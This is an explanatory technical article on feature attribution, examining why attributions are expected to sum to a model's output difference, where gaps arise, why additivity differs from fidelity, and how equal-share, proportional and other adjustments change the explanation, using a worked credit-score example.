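# Adjusting explanations to add up to a model's output: what the adjustment preserves and what it hides

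## Why explanations are expected to add up, and why raw ones often do not

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An *attribution* is a list of numbers, each giving the amount that one input feature or one component inside the model contributed to the output. Engineers use attributions to look for faults in a model, and companies use them to give people reasons for automated decisions.

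Many attribution methods are based on the rule that contributions should sum to the difference between the model's output and some reference value. The computed contributions often do not, so software or researchers adjust them until they do. This sometimes improves the explanation, but in other cases it only removes the sign that the explanation was wrong.

### The sum an attribution should reach

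Take a lender whose model f turns three facts about an applicant into a credit score. Write i for income, d for debt and h for length of credit history. On each scale 0 stands for an average applicant and 1 for the applicant who wants an explanation. With invented numbers, the model is

f = 600 + 30i − 20d + 40h + 30ih.

The last term is an interaction, which adds extra points when a high income goes with a long history. The applicant is the input x and scores 680. The average applicant, who scores 600, is the *baseline* x′, the reference input that the explanation compares x with. The *target total* is f(x) − f(x′), which is 80 points here. Some methods average over many baselines, in which case the mean baseline output replaces f(x′), as Lelièvre and Chen (2024) describe in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*.

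*Additivity* means that the attributions sum to the target total. The literature also calls it completeness, efficiency, local accuracy, summation-to-delta or conservation. Conservation usually refers to methods that divide up the whole output f(x), which is equivalent when the baseline output is zero. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call additivity the closest thing the field has to "a universal target".

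The expectation makes most sense for linear models. Without the interaction term, the applicant's income would add 30 points whatever the other two features were, and the contributions 30, −20 and 40 would account for the whole difference. Additivity also has a practical use. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe it as a sanity check on the method's accounting, and as clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, such as when a model sets insurance premiums from credit features. For one chemistry model, they report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%. Percentages like these need contributions that add up to the total. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) treats additivity as the critical property of an attribution because it ties the numbers to the quantity being explained.

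Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, are more skeptical of additivity. They argue that real features interact and correlate, so additivity imposes an ideal that the model does not meet, and the tidy result can give data scientists unjustified confidence. The credit model partly supports their argument. Its 30 interaction points belong to income and history jointly, but a list with one number per feature has to assign them to individual features.

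Simple methods count interactions the wrong number of times. Suppose an analyst starts from the applicant and resets one feature at a time to the baseline. Resetting income lowers the score by 60, resetting debt raises it by 20, and resetting history lowers it by 70, so the attributions are 60, −20 and 70. They sum to 110 because this method counts the interaction twice. If the analyst instead starts from the baseline and changes one feature at a time to the applicant's value, the attributions are 30, −20 and 40. They sum to 50 because this method leaves the interaction out. The *gap* is the target total minus the sum of the raw attributions, which is −30 in the first case and +30 in the second. An *adjustment* is any change to an explanation that makes the gap zero.

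*Fidelity*, or faithfulness, is a separate property. It is how well the explanation matches what the model computes, or what it would do if its input changed. One common measure compares the change in output that the attributions predict for an altered input with the change that actually occurs.

### Two methods that add up when computed exactly

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's joint payoff among the members. For a model, the procedure starts at the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one after another, and credits each feature with the change in output at its turn. It does this for every possible order and takes the average. Income earns 30 points in the orders where it comes before history and 60 in the others, so its Shapley value is 45. History gets 55 in the same way, and debt gets −20. These sum to 80, and must: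 in any single order the steps lead from 600 to 680, so the changes sum to 80, and so does their average. Written over subsets of the n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over the subsets without i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. SHAP, the best-known family of tools built on this idea, often replaces the single baseline with an expected output, as in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019).

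Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, works with gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates each feature's gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For income the gradient is 30 + 30h. It rises from 30 to 60 along the line and averages 45, the same as the Shapley value. Additivity follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Over each small step, the features' shares sum to the change in output, and together the steps take the output from 600 to 680. The two methods can disagree. For example, if a model returns the smaller of two inputs, then moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3) changes the output by 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to the first input, while the Shapley value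 assigns one half to each. Both lists are exact and add up. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is "somewhat subjective".

### Where a gap comes from

Some methods do not guarantee additivity. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, gives every subset of features equal weight, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that its raw values generally do not sum to the target total. If a lender grants a 40-point bonus only when three conditions hold together, each condition has a Banzhaf value of 10, so the values sum to 30 and leave a gap of 10. The gap is not an error, and it matters only to someone who reads the numbers as shares of the total. The feature rankings often resemble those from Shapley values.

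Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the gradient at that input, can produce attributions that add up to far less than the change in output. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output rises by 0.993, but the attribution is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened by x = 1. The attribution misses nearly the whole effect, so the model's only feature looks almost irrelevant.

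**Coarse numerical integration.** A computer replaces the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum over m points on the line. In the credit model the attributions then sum to 80 + 30/m, which is 110 with one step, 83 with ten and 80.3 with a hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if needed. Their highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of this gap equals the error in the numerical integral of the total. A small gap that keeps shrinking as the steps increase is therefore harmless rounding. But the gap measures only the error in the total, so it is zero if income comes out ten points too high and history ten too low. Variants of the method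 can add other errors. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), Michiels, Ismail and colleagues also have to estimate how the path itself changes from point to point, and they warn that the two errors compound when there are too few points.

**The software may use too few samples.** Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey judge generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Models built from decision trees are an exception because a special algorithm computes their values exactly and quickly. For other models, the software estimates the values from a sample of subsets. If it draws subsets separately for each feature, it may credit income with 60 points and history with 70, leaving a gap of −30 that tends to shrink as the sample grows.

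But many samplers cannot show such a gap. One that draws whole orders of the features gets the exact sum from a single draw. The order income, debt, history gives contributions of 30, −20 and 70, which correctly add up to 80, although two of the three are wrong by 15 points. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019), a model gave one *Titanic* passenger a 0.96 probability of surviving, and the contributions to that prediction changed with the order of the variables. KernelSHAP, a widely used sampler, fits its contributions by regression with the correct sum as a hard constraint, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) builds in a similar one. With these tools, a zero gap is no evidence that the sample was large enough, and the spread between repeated runs is a much better check.

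**Some propagation rules lose signal.** Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it backwards through a neural network, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. If every layer passes on all that it received, the inputs' shares sum to the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analyses Gradient × Input as a form of this propagation and identifies two places where the total is not preserved in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One is the attention head, which mixes information between words using weights that themselves depend on the words. The other is LayerNorm, a step that rescales a set of numbers to a standard spread. The fraction that survives LayerNorm is ε/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance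 of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through. This happens because scaling all the inputs up together hardly changes LayerNorm's output, so the gradients cancel.

Rounding does not cause this mismatch, and more computation does not fix it. On a model that classifies handwritten digits, the sums moved in almost the opposite direction to the outputs they were supposed to match. Ali and colleagues repaired the rule by treating the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while computing the explanation. The sums then followed the outputs closely. Small gaps remained, probably from bias terms, which are constants inside the network that belong to no input. Ali and colleagues also tested the order of the attributions by adding the most relevant inputs first and recording how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose. The repair raised the score on this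 test from 0.847 to 0.908 for film reviews, but only from 0.942 to 0.948 for the digits. So an explanation can rank the inputs nearly as well as the repaired one even when its sum is badly wrong.

A gap can also arise when the method leaves out an input. A transformer receives each word's position as well as the word itself, and Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier propagation methods gave position no share. When the network adds position to the word at the input, this omission breaks additivity. They add a separate entry for position's share. Spreading the missing amount over the words would also have closed the gap, but it would have credited the words with the effect of their order.

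Scores can also add up correctly without explaining the output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) describes how propagating scores through skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserves their sum but may make individual scores extremely large. For example, an output of 80 could be split into scores of 5,080 and −5,000.

Shapley values take a lot of computation, so some researchers train a second model, called an explainer, to predict them. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this and then adds the same constant to every feature's number so that the numbers sum to the required total. It proves that the corrected numbers are exact Shapley values if the explainer is expressive enough and its training reaches the optimum, though real training rarely does. Any gap between the uncorrected sum and the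 required total is then a prediction error, and a large gap means that the explainer is wrong about this particular case.

To study a network, researchers sometimes replace part of it with a more interpretable model, which may reproduce the original part's output poorly. Suppose the replacement for the credit model's interaction term returns 18 points where the original returns 30. Even perfect attributions for the modified model then sum to 68, which is 12 points short of the original model's output. More steps or samples will not recover those points, because they come from something the replacement does not represent. Researchers can record the 12 points separately as an error node or spread them over the components they understand.

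**Software faults.** The most commonly suspected fault is a mismatch of scales. Suppose the lender converts scores into probabilities of repayment, 0.50 for the baseline and 0.90 for the applicant. The attributions should then add up to 0.40 in probability, but to 2.20 in log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers work internally. If the software explains log-odds and the user checks the sum against the probability, the gap is −1.80. The attributions may still be correct for the log-odds. Shrinking them all by the same factor would make them add up to 0.40, but probability is a curved function of log-odds, so the results would not in general be the right attributions for the probability. The first item on Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist is that authors should state which output they explain. Checking against the wrong baseline produces the same kind of gap.

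### Two explanations with a gap of zero

The analyst who raised one feature at a time got 30 for income, −20 for debt and 40 for history, which left a gap of 30 points. Adding 10 to each number closes the gap and gives 40, −10 and 50. (*ESENSC* (2026) similarly divides its leftover equally among the features it counts as active.) The exact Shapley values are 45, −20 and 55, which also sum to 80. But an applicant who reads the adjusted list will think that the debt lowers the score by 10 points, when bringing it down to the average would raise the score by 20. The number for debt was right before the adjustment, because debt had no part in the original error.

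Researchers who know the true contributions can compare them with an explanation's list number by number, as *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) does. The applicant has only a list and a total, so they cannot make this comparison. Computing the scores exactly would not guarantee a good explanation either, since *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models for which even exact SHAP scores mislead. An adjusted explanation and a correct one can both have a gap of zero, so the applicant cannot tell them apart by the gap alone.

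## Adding up and being faithful are different properties

In general, a gap of zero is neither sufficient nor necessary for fidelity. For simple arithmetical reasons, a list can add up without being a faithful explanation. Whether a list that does not add up is unfaithful depends on what someone wants to learn from the explanation.

### Why adding up is not enough

Additivity is a single equation, so for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels it fixes the sum of 50,176 attributions and leaves 50,175 of them free. If a classifier's score for "dog" is 10 points above its baseline score, the attributions must sum to 10. A map that gives every pixel the value 1 meets this requirement exactly once each value is divided by 50,176 and multiplied by 10, but it is a uniform gray square with no information about where the dog is. The paper on soft local completeness, a method that imposes many sums instead of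 one, makes the same point. This rescaling works on any map whose values do not sum to zero, including random noise.

A flat list can even be the exact Shapley value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that multiplies together independent inputs that average zero. The expected output is zero until every feature is known, so the Shapley value splits the product equally. For inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets 6.67. This is a defensible way to divide credit among three indispensable features, but it doesn't help someone who wants to raise the output. Adding 1 to the first input raises the output by 20, while adding 1 to the third raises it by only 2.

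Their other example has one feature, so additivity alone determines its attribution. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and the attribution must be +2. That score is the model's maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but this person might conclude from the positive attribution that a higher x would raise it.

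Two different lists can also add up for what is in practice the same model. Kumar and colleagues add a feature C that is an exact copy of feature B, and use the version of the Shapley value that uses known features to predict the missing ones. Suppose knowing either A or B alone raises the expected output by 10, and knowing both raises it by 40. Then A and B get 20 each. If C counts as a third feature, A gets 23.3 while B and C get 8.3 each. Both lists sum to 40. If B were a sensitive characteristic and C a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits could report different numbers for B even though both lists added up correctly.

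*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) studies explanations that rebuild a model's output from human-level concepts, and it measures the two properties separately. Additivity error is the mismatch between the attributions and the rebuilt output, and attribution error is the mismatch between the attributions and the original model's output. When the last step of the rebuilt model is linear apart from a constant, three common attribution rules have zero additivity error, but their attribution error equals the rebuilt model's entire error, however large that is.

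### A theorem about additive and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result about methods that are both additive (they say "complete") and *linear*. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, as long as the model is smooth enough along the path from the baseline.

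The theorem is about a model's local behavior, meaning how the output would change if one feature moved a little from its present value. An applicant needs this information to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, and a hospital needs it to check whether a watermark on an X-ray affects its model's output.

In a model without interactions, the two properties completely determine the attributions. If feature j acts through its own function fⱼ, its attribution has to be

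φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

where the expectation runs over the baseline inputs. The formula contains the height of the function at the input and its average height over the baselines. It does not contain the slope at the input.

Suppose two lenders' models both give no points for income at the baseline value of 0 and 45 points at the applicant's value of 1. Near the applicant, lender A's function rises from 35 points at 0.9 to 55 at 1.1, while lender B's falls from 55 to 35. Every additive and linear method gives income +45 in both cases, though a small increase in income raises the applicant's score with A and lowers it with B. If A's function stays the same near the applicant but its value at the baseline goes from 0 to 65, the attribution drops to −20, even though small changes in the applicant's income still have the same effect on the score.

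The theorem rests on two assumptions that let anyone build such examples at will:

- The feature is continuous, and part of the baseline lies outside the interval of interest. An all-black image usually does. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the interval is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

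Under these assumptions, for any local behavior and any number, some model has that behavior near the input and that number as its attribution.

Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. Specificity is the probability that they accept "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that they reject it when "falls" is true, each taken for the model that makes it lowest. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that specificity plus sensitivity is at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. The proof uses one rising and one falling model whose attributions are all zero. The person sees the same attributions for both, so they reject "rises" with the same probability p. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p.

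This is a worst-case result, and it does not imply that SHAP misleads people half the time on the models they train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues blame this failure on both the total that the attributions must reach and the distant baseline. The baseline seems to me to matter more. The counterexamples contain no interactions, so the Banzhaf value and the effect of resetting one feature at a time to the baseline both equal the Shapley value. Neither method is additive in general, yet both fail on the same pairs of models. Looking close to the input does help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which uses no baseline, detects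 local sensitivity perfectly for small enough changes, while additive and linear methods still cannot guarantee better than chance.

The theorem may no longer apply to a method after an adjustment. For example, rescaling gradients so that they add up makes the number for income depend on the slopes for debt and history, which breaks linearity. But rescaling keeps the ratios between the gradients, so it preserves some local information.

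### The experiments, and the limits of the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions work better on real models than in the worst case. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up or down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. From these outputs, they determined whether raising the feature is better than lowering it and whether the output is unusually sensitive to it. They then tried 40 thresholds for predicting these answers from an attribution and plotted true positives against false positives.

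SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed near chance in almost every experiment. Three local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input). On the image test, which concerned single pixels, all the methods were close to chance, including the non-additive ones. That test therefore provides little evidence about additivity, and the tabular results are more informative. The results are plotted as curves without summary scores, so the size of the differences is hard to state.

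The theorem does undermine a common way of reading attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Without further knowledge of the model, that inference is not guaranteed to be correct.

The theorem does not cover linear models, where the usual methods recover local behavior exactly. The proof covers the version of SHAP that fills in missing features independently of the known ones, but not the version that predicts them from the known ones. It covers continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. Most importantly, the theorem does not address how many of the points between the applicant and the baseline are due to income, which is 45 for both lenders above.

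A method with both completeness and linearity cannot guarantee reliable answers to local questions about arbitrary models. Some later summaries overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) refers to a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

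Someone who wants to know how the output changes near a particular input can instead query the model directly. In a ten-feature example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

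### A method built to conserve its total

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a good test case because conservation is its founding principle. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and records how far the output falls. Its first example is the product of 2, 3 and 4. A propagation rule called AttnLRP splits relevance equally wherever two quantities multiply. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the input 4 gets 12 of the final 24, and the bracket's 12 splits into 6 for 2 and 6 for 3. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), the input 2 gets 12, and 3 and 4 get 6 each. The function is the same and the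 scores add up to 24 both times, but the input ranked most important changes from 4 to 2. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both networks, for a sum of 72.

The same thing happened in two small networks trained to classify handwritten digits, which shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP maps correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both networks, because it depends only on the function a network computes, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

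You et al. then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, an older transformer language model, using two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB. CP-LRP is the repaired rule from Ali et al., which sends no relevance through the attention weights. They also scored each method by removing words in order of relevance. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant words are removed first and slowly when they are removed last.

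| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Removal-order score, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST, two rules designed around the same conservation principle have correlations with leave-one-out that differ by more than a factor of two. Integrated Gradients, which is also additive, has almost no correlation with it. You et al. suggest one cause, which is similar to the gray square case. When a network's attention is uniform by default, propagation spreads relevance evenly over the words, even if removing any one of them would barely change the output.

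Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, however. It scored below both propagation rules on removal order, and hiding a word can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. The study is limited to BERT and one small attention network. It is good evidence that conserving the total does not determine how the individual scores relate to the effects of removal, but weaker evidence about which rule is best.

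You et al. scaled every map to sum to one before comparing them. Multiplying a list by a positive number does not change its correlation with anything, so it neither improves nor damages an explanation as measured by correlation. Dividing by a negative sum, however, reverses the sign of every value and therefore of the correlation.

### Why a faithful explanation need not add up

Suppose the lender's model gives a score of 680 to everyone whose features are close to the applicant's. A small change to income, debt or history then has no effect, so a faithful list of local effects is 0, 0, 0. The target total is still 80, so adjusting the three values to reach it would make them wrong. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves more generally that no method can both be additive relative to a baseline and give zero to every feature that has no effect near the input.

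*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by counting parameters. A linear model of D features has D weights and a constant, and a list of D attributions cannot represent all D + 1 numbers. For piecewise linear models, the paper proves that such a list cannot in general both add up and depend only on the weights that apply around the input.

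Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, object to additivity as a universal requirement. They distinguish attribution, which is the amount of an output that belongs to a component, from *influence*, which is how sensitive the output is to that component. Their own measure is the average gradient over a chosen set of inputs. In a linear model it returns each feature's coefficient, and the coefficients need not sum to the output. In the credit model of the previous section, the slopes at the applicant are 60, −20 and 70 points per unit, but their sum is meaningless because the units differ. If the lender changed the income scale so that the applicant stood at 10 instead of 1, the slope for income would be 6 and the sum would fall from 110 to 56, without changing anyone's score.

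Dhamdhere and colleagues argued that influence measures sometimes give unintuitive results. Leino and colleagues reply that this argument assumes additivity, a position they find "difficult to get behind". They point out that even in voting theory, where the Shapley value has long served as an index of power, not every index is additive. They cite Straffin's proof that the choice between an additive and a non-additive index depends on how independent the inputs are.

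Suppose three people vote by majority rule. A voter is decisive when the other two disagree. If each votes independently by tossing a coin, each is decisive with probability 1/2, and the three probabilities sum to 1.5. This probability is the voter's Banzhaf index. Now suppose the voters share a leaning, so that each votes yes with the same probability p, and p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each is then decisive with probability 1/3, the average of 2p(1 − p), and the probabilities sum to 1. This probability is the voter's Shapley index. Both indices are exact probabilities, and the right choice depends on how the voters behave, not on what the probabilities sum to.

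### What additivity is good for

Additivity is still useful, partly because it fixes the units of the explanation. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* computes Shapley values for many features derived from each signal on a patient's monitor. To get one number per signal, it adds these values instead of averaging them, because sums, unlike averages, stay on the scale of the model's output. A doctor can then compare one signal's contribution with the predicted risk.

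Additivity also rules out arbitrary scaling. A list of 45, −20 and 55 ranks the features in the same order as 450, −200 and 550, but only the first adds up to an 80-point difference. Any list with a nonzero sum has exactly one multiple that adds up to the required difference, so additivity fixes the scale of the numbers without restricting their pattern.

The case for requiring an explanation to add up is strongest when the question is about dividing credit, such as what percentage of a prediction comes from each feature. A list with an unexplained gap is then incomplete at best. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) describes the intuition as accounting exactly for all of the change in the output. Kumar and colleagues, who criticize Shapley values, accept that a full set of them can answer "why this output rather than the average one?", but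 they worry that the average may not match any real case and so may be an odd comparison.

### Additivity as a score for fidelity

Researchers sometimes evaluate explanations with axiomatic tests, which check for properties that an ideal explanation would have. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) includes a test of whether attributions add up to the model's output. Additive methods such as Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP pass by construction, so using this as a test of fidelity favors them automatically, and we learn nothing about the model when they pass.

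The circularity can also hide inside a measure that looks more general. Researchers call the mismatch between predicted and actual changes in output *infidelity*:

INFD = E_I [ (φᵀI − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ],

where I is a change subtracted from the input and lower values are better. In the credit model, every feature moves by 1 between the applicant and the baseline. If the only change tested is that full move, φᵀI is the sum of the attributions and the formula is simply the squared gap. If the tester resets one feature at a time instead, the same formula compares the attributions with the true effects of 60, −20 and 70.

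| Attributions for income, debt and history | Infidelity, full move to baseline | Infidelity, one feature at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 60, −20, 70 (resetting one feature at a time) | 900 | 0 |
| 45, −20, 55 (Shapley value) | 0 | 150 |
| 40, −10, 50 (raised one at a time, then adjusted) | 0 | 300 |
| 30, −20, 40 (raised one at a time, not adjusted) | 900 | 600 |
| 26.7, 26.7, 26.7 (flat) | 0 | 1,722 |

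The flat list adds up exactly but has the largest error in the last column. The equal adjustment halves that error because it moves income and history closer to their true effects by more than it moves debt away from its true effect. So an adjustment can improve fidelity by one criterion while making a correct number wrong.

Such disagreement is common. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyze eight criteria and show how they differ in what they take an explanation to claim. Some test whether the numbers predict changes in the output. Others test whether disturbing the top-ranked features changes it, or whether those features are enough to preserve it. (Simulatability tests, which check whether people can predict a model's output from its explanation, are different again.)

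One constructed example is a model with four features and an output of 20, where removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The example compares three explanations on three criteria. Two of the criteria are sufficiency, which is the loss of output when only the two top-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness, which is the loss when those two are removed.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
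|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one of the two properties. The one with zero infidelity sums to 18, not the target of 20, so forcing it to add up would increase its infidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying its purpose. Their main case is the notice US lenders must send to people they deny credit, listing the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Credit history and credit use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a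 notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Single-feature effects can also miss conditions that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two conditions holds, and an applicant meets both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so each condition has an effect of zero. The Shapley value would assign half the penalty to each. The notice does not have to state amounts, so there is no direct legal reason to prefer numbers that add up. A lender who ranks reasons by Shapley value has to argue that the applicant needs to know each reason's share of the total.

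## Ways of closing the gap, and what each one changes

Someone who needs attributions that add up has several ways to get them, and the choice determines which comparisons between the numbers remain valid. Most of the common adjustments follow one formula. Write rᵢ for the raw attribution of feature i and g for the gap. The adjusted attribution is

aᵢ = rᵢ + wᵢ × g,

where the weights wᵢ sum to 1. The changes then sum to g, so the adjusted list reaches the target total whatever the individual weights are.

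Suppose a model has four features, A to D, with true attributions of 3, 1, 0 and −1, which sum to the target total of 3. A fast approximation returns 2, 1, 0.4 and −0.8. These sum to 2.6 and leave a gap of 0.4. The total squared error is 1² + 0² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 1.20, most of it from A.

| Adjustment | A | B | C | D | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.20 |
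| Equal shares | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.16 |
| Proportional scaling | 2.31 | 1.15 | 0.46 | −0.92 | 0.72 |
| Shares weighted by variance | 2.36 | 1.02 | 0.42 | −0.79 | 0.63 |
| Separate residual term of 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.20 |

The order of the errors in the last column is particular to this example, and other true values would change it. The effects on the pattern of the raw list are more general:

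| Adjustment | Differences | Ratios | Signs | Zeros | Ranking by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Kept | Change | Can flip | Lost | Can change |
| Proportional scaling | All multiplied by one factor | Kept | Kept if the factor is positive | Kept | Kept |
| Shares weighted by variance | Can change | Can change | Can flip | Kept only where the variance is zero | Can change |
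| Residual term | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### Equal shares

Splitting the gap equally among d features gives each one a weight of 1/d, so every entry changes by the same amount. In the example, A stays 1 point above B, but the ratio of A to C falls from 5 to 4.2.

Dividing the gap g equally among d features changes a raw value of exactly zero to g/d. If 97 of 100 features have a raw value of zero, those 97 receive 97% of the gap. Each receives only 1% of it, but a reader can no longer see which features the model ignored.

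A larger gap can also change which features look important. If the gap in the example were 1.2, C would rise to 0.7 and D to −0.5. C, whose true contribution is zero, would then look more important than D.

### Why equal shares never increase the total squared error

The best argument for equal shares is a proof in *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021). FastSHAP is a neural network that predicts Shapley values in a single pass, but its predictions do not automatically add up to the model's output. Jethani and colleagues correct this by giving each feature an equal share of the gap, a step they call additive efficient normalization, and prove that it brings the estimates closer to the true values.

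Write tᵢ for the true attributions. The adjusted list and the true list both sum to the target, so the differences aᵢ − tᵢ sum to zero. Each raw value is rᵢ = aᵢ − g/d. Subtracting tᵢ, squaring and summing gives

Σ(rᵢ − tᵢ)² = Σ(aᵢ − tᵢ)² − (2g/d) Σ(aᵢ − tᵢ) + g²/d.

The middle term is zero, so the adjustment reduces the total squared error by exactly g²/d. The lists with the correct sum form a flat surface, and adding an equal share of the gap to each entry moves the raw list to the nearest point on it. The true list lies on the same surface, so the raw, adjusted and true lists form a right-angled triangle, and the result follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

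(The appendix that contains this proof prints the correction with a minus sign where it needs a plus. Subtracting 0.1 from each entry in the example would double the gap and raise the error to 1.32. The paper's main text and its training algorithm have the correct sign.)

In the example g²/d is 0.16/4 = 0.04, so the squared error falls from 1.20 to 1.16. But B, C and D all get worse. B was exactly right and is now off by 0.1. The guarantee covers only the squared error of all entries together, so individual entries can get worse, and so can other measures of error. The total absolute error in the example rises from 1.6 to 1.8.

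The proof also assumes that the true values sum to the target. This holds for Shapley values, but local effects need not sum to the target.

Even for Shapley values, the software may adjust to the wrong target. If the target is off by δ and the raw sum is off by g, the adjustment changes the total squared error by (δ² − g²)/d, so it increases the error whenever the target is further from the correct total than the raw sum was. In the example, adjusting to a target of 5 instead of 3 raises the error from 1.20 to 2.16. This matters for FastSHAP, whose default target comes from a second model that imitates the original when features are missing. The attributions then add up to the second model's output, which may differ from the original model's output.

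No other set of weights has the same guarantee. With eᵢ = rᵢ − tᵢ for the raw errors, the change in total squared error under any weights is

g² Σwᵢ² + 2g Σwᵢeᵢ.

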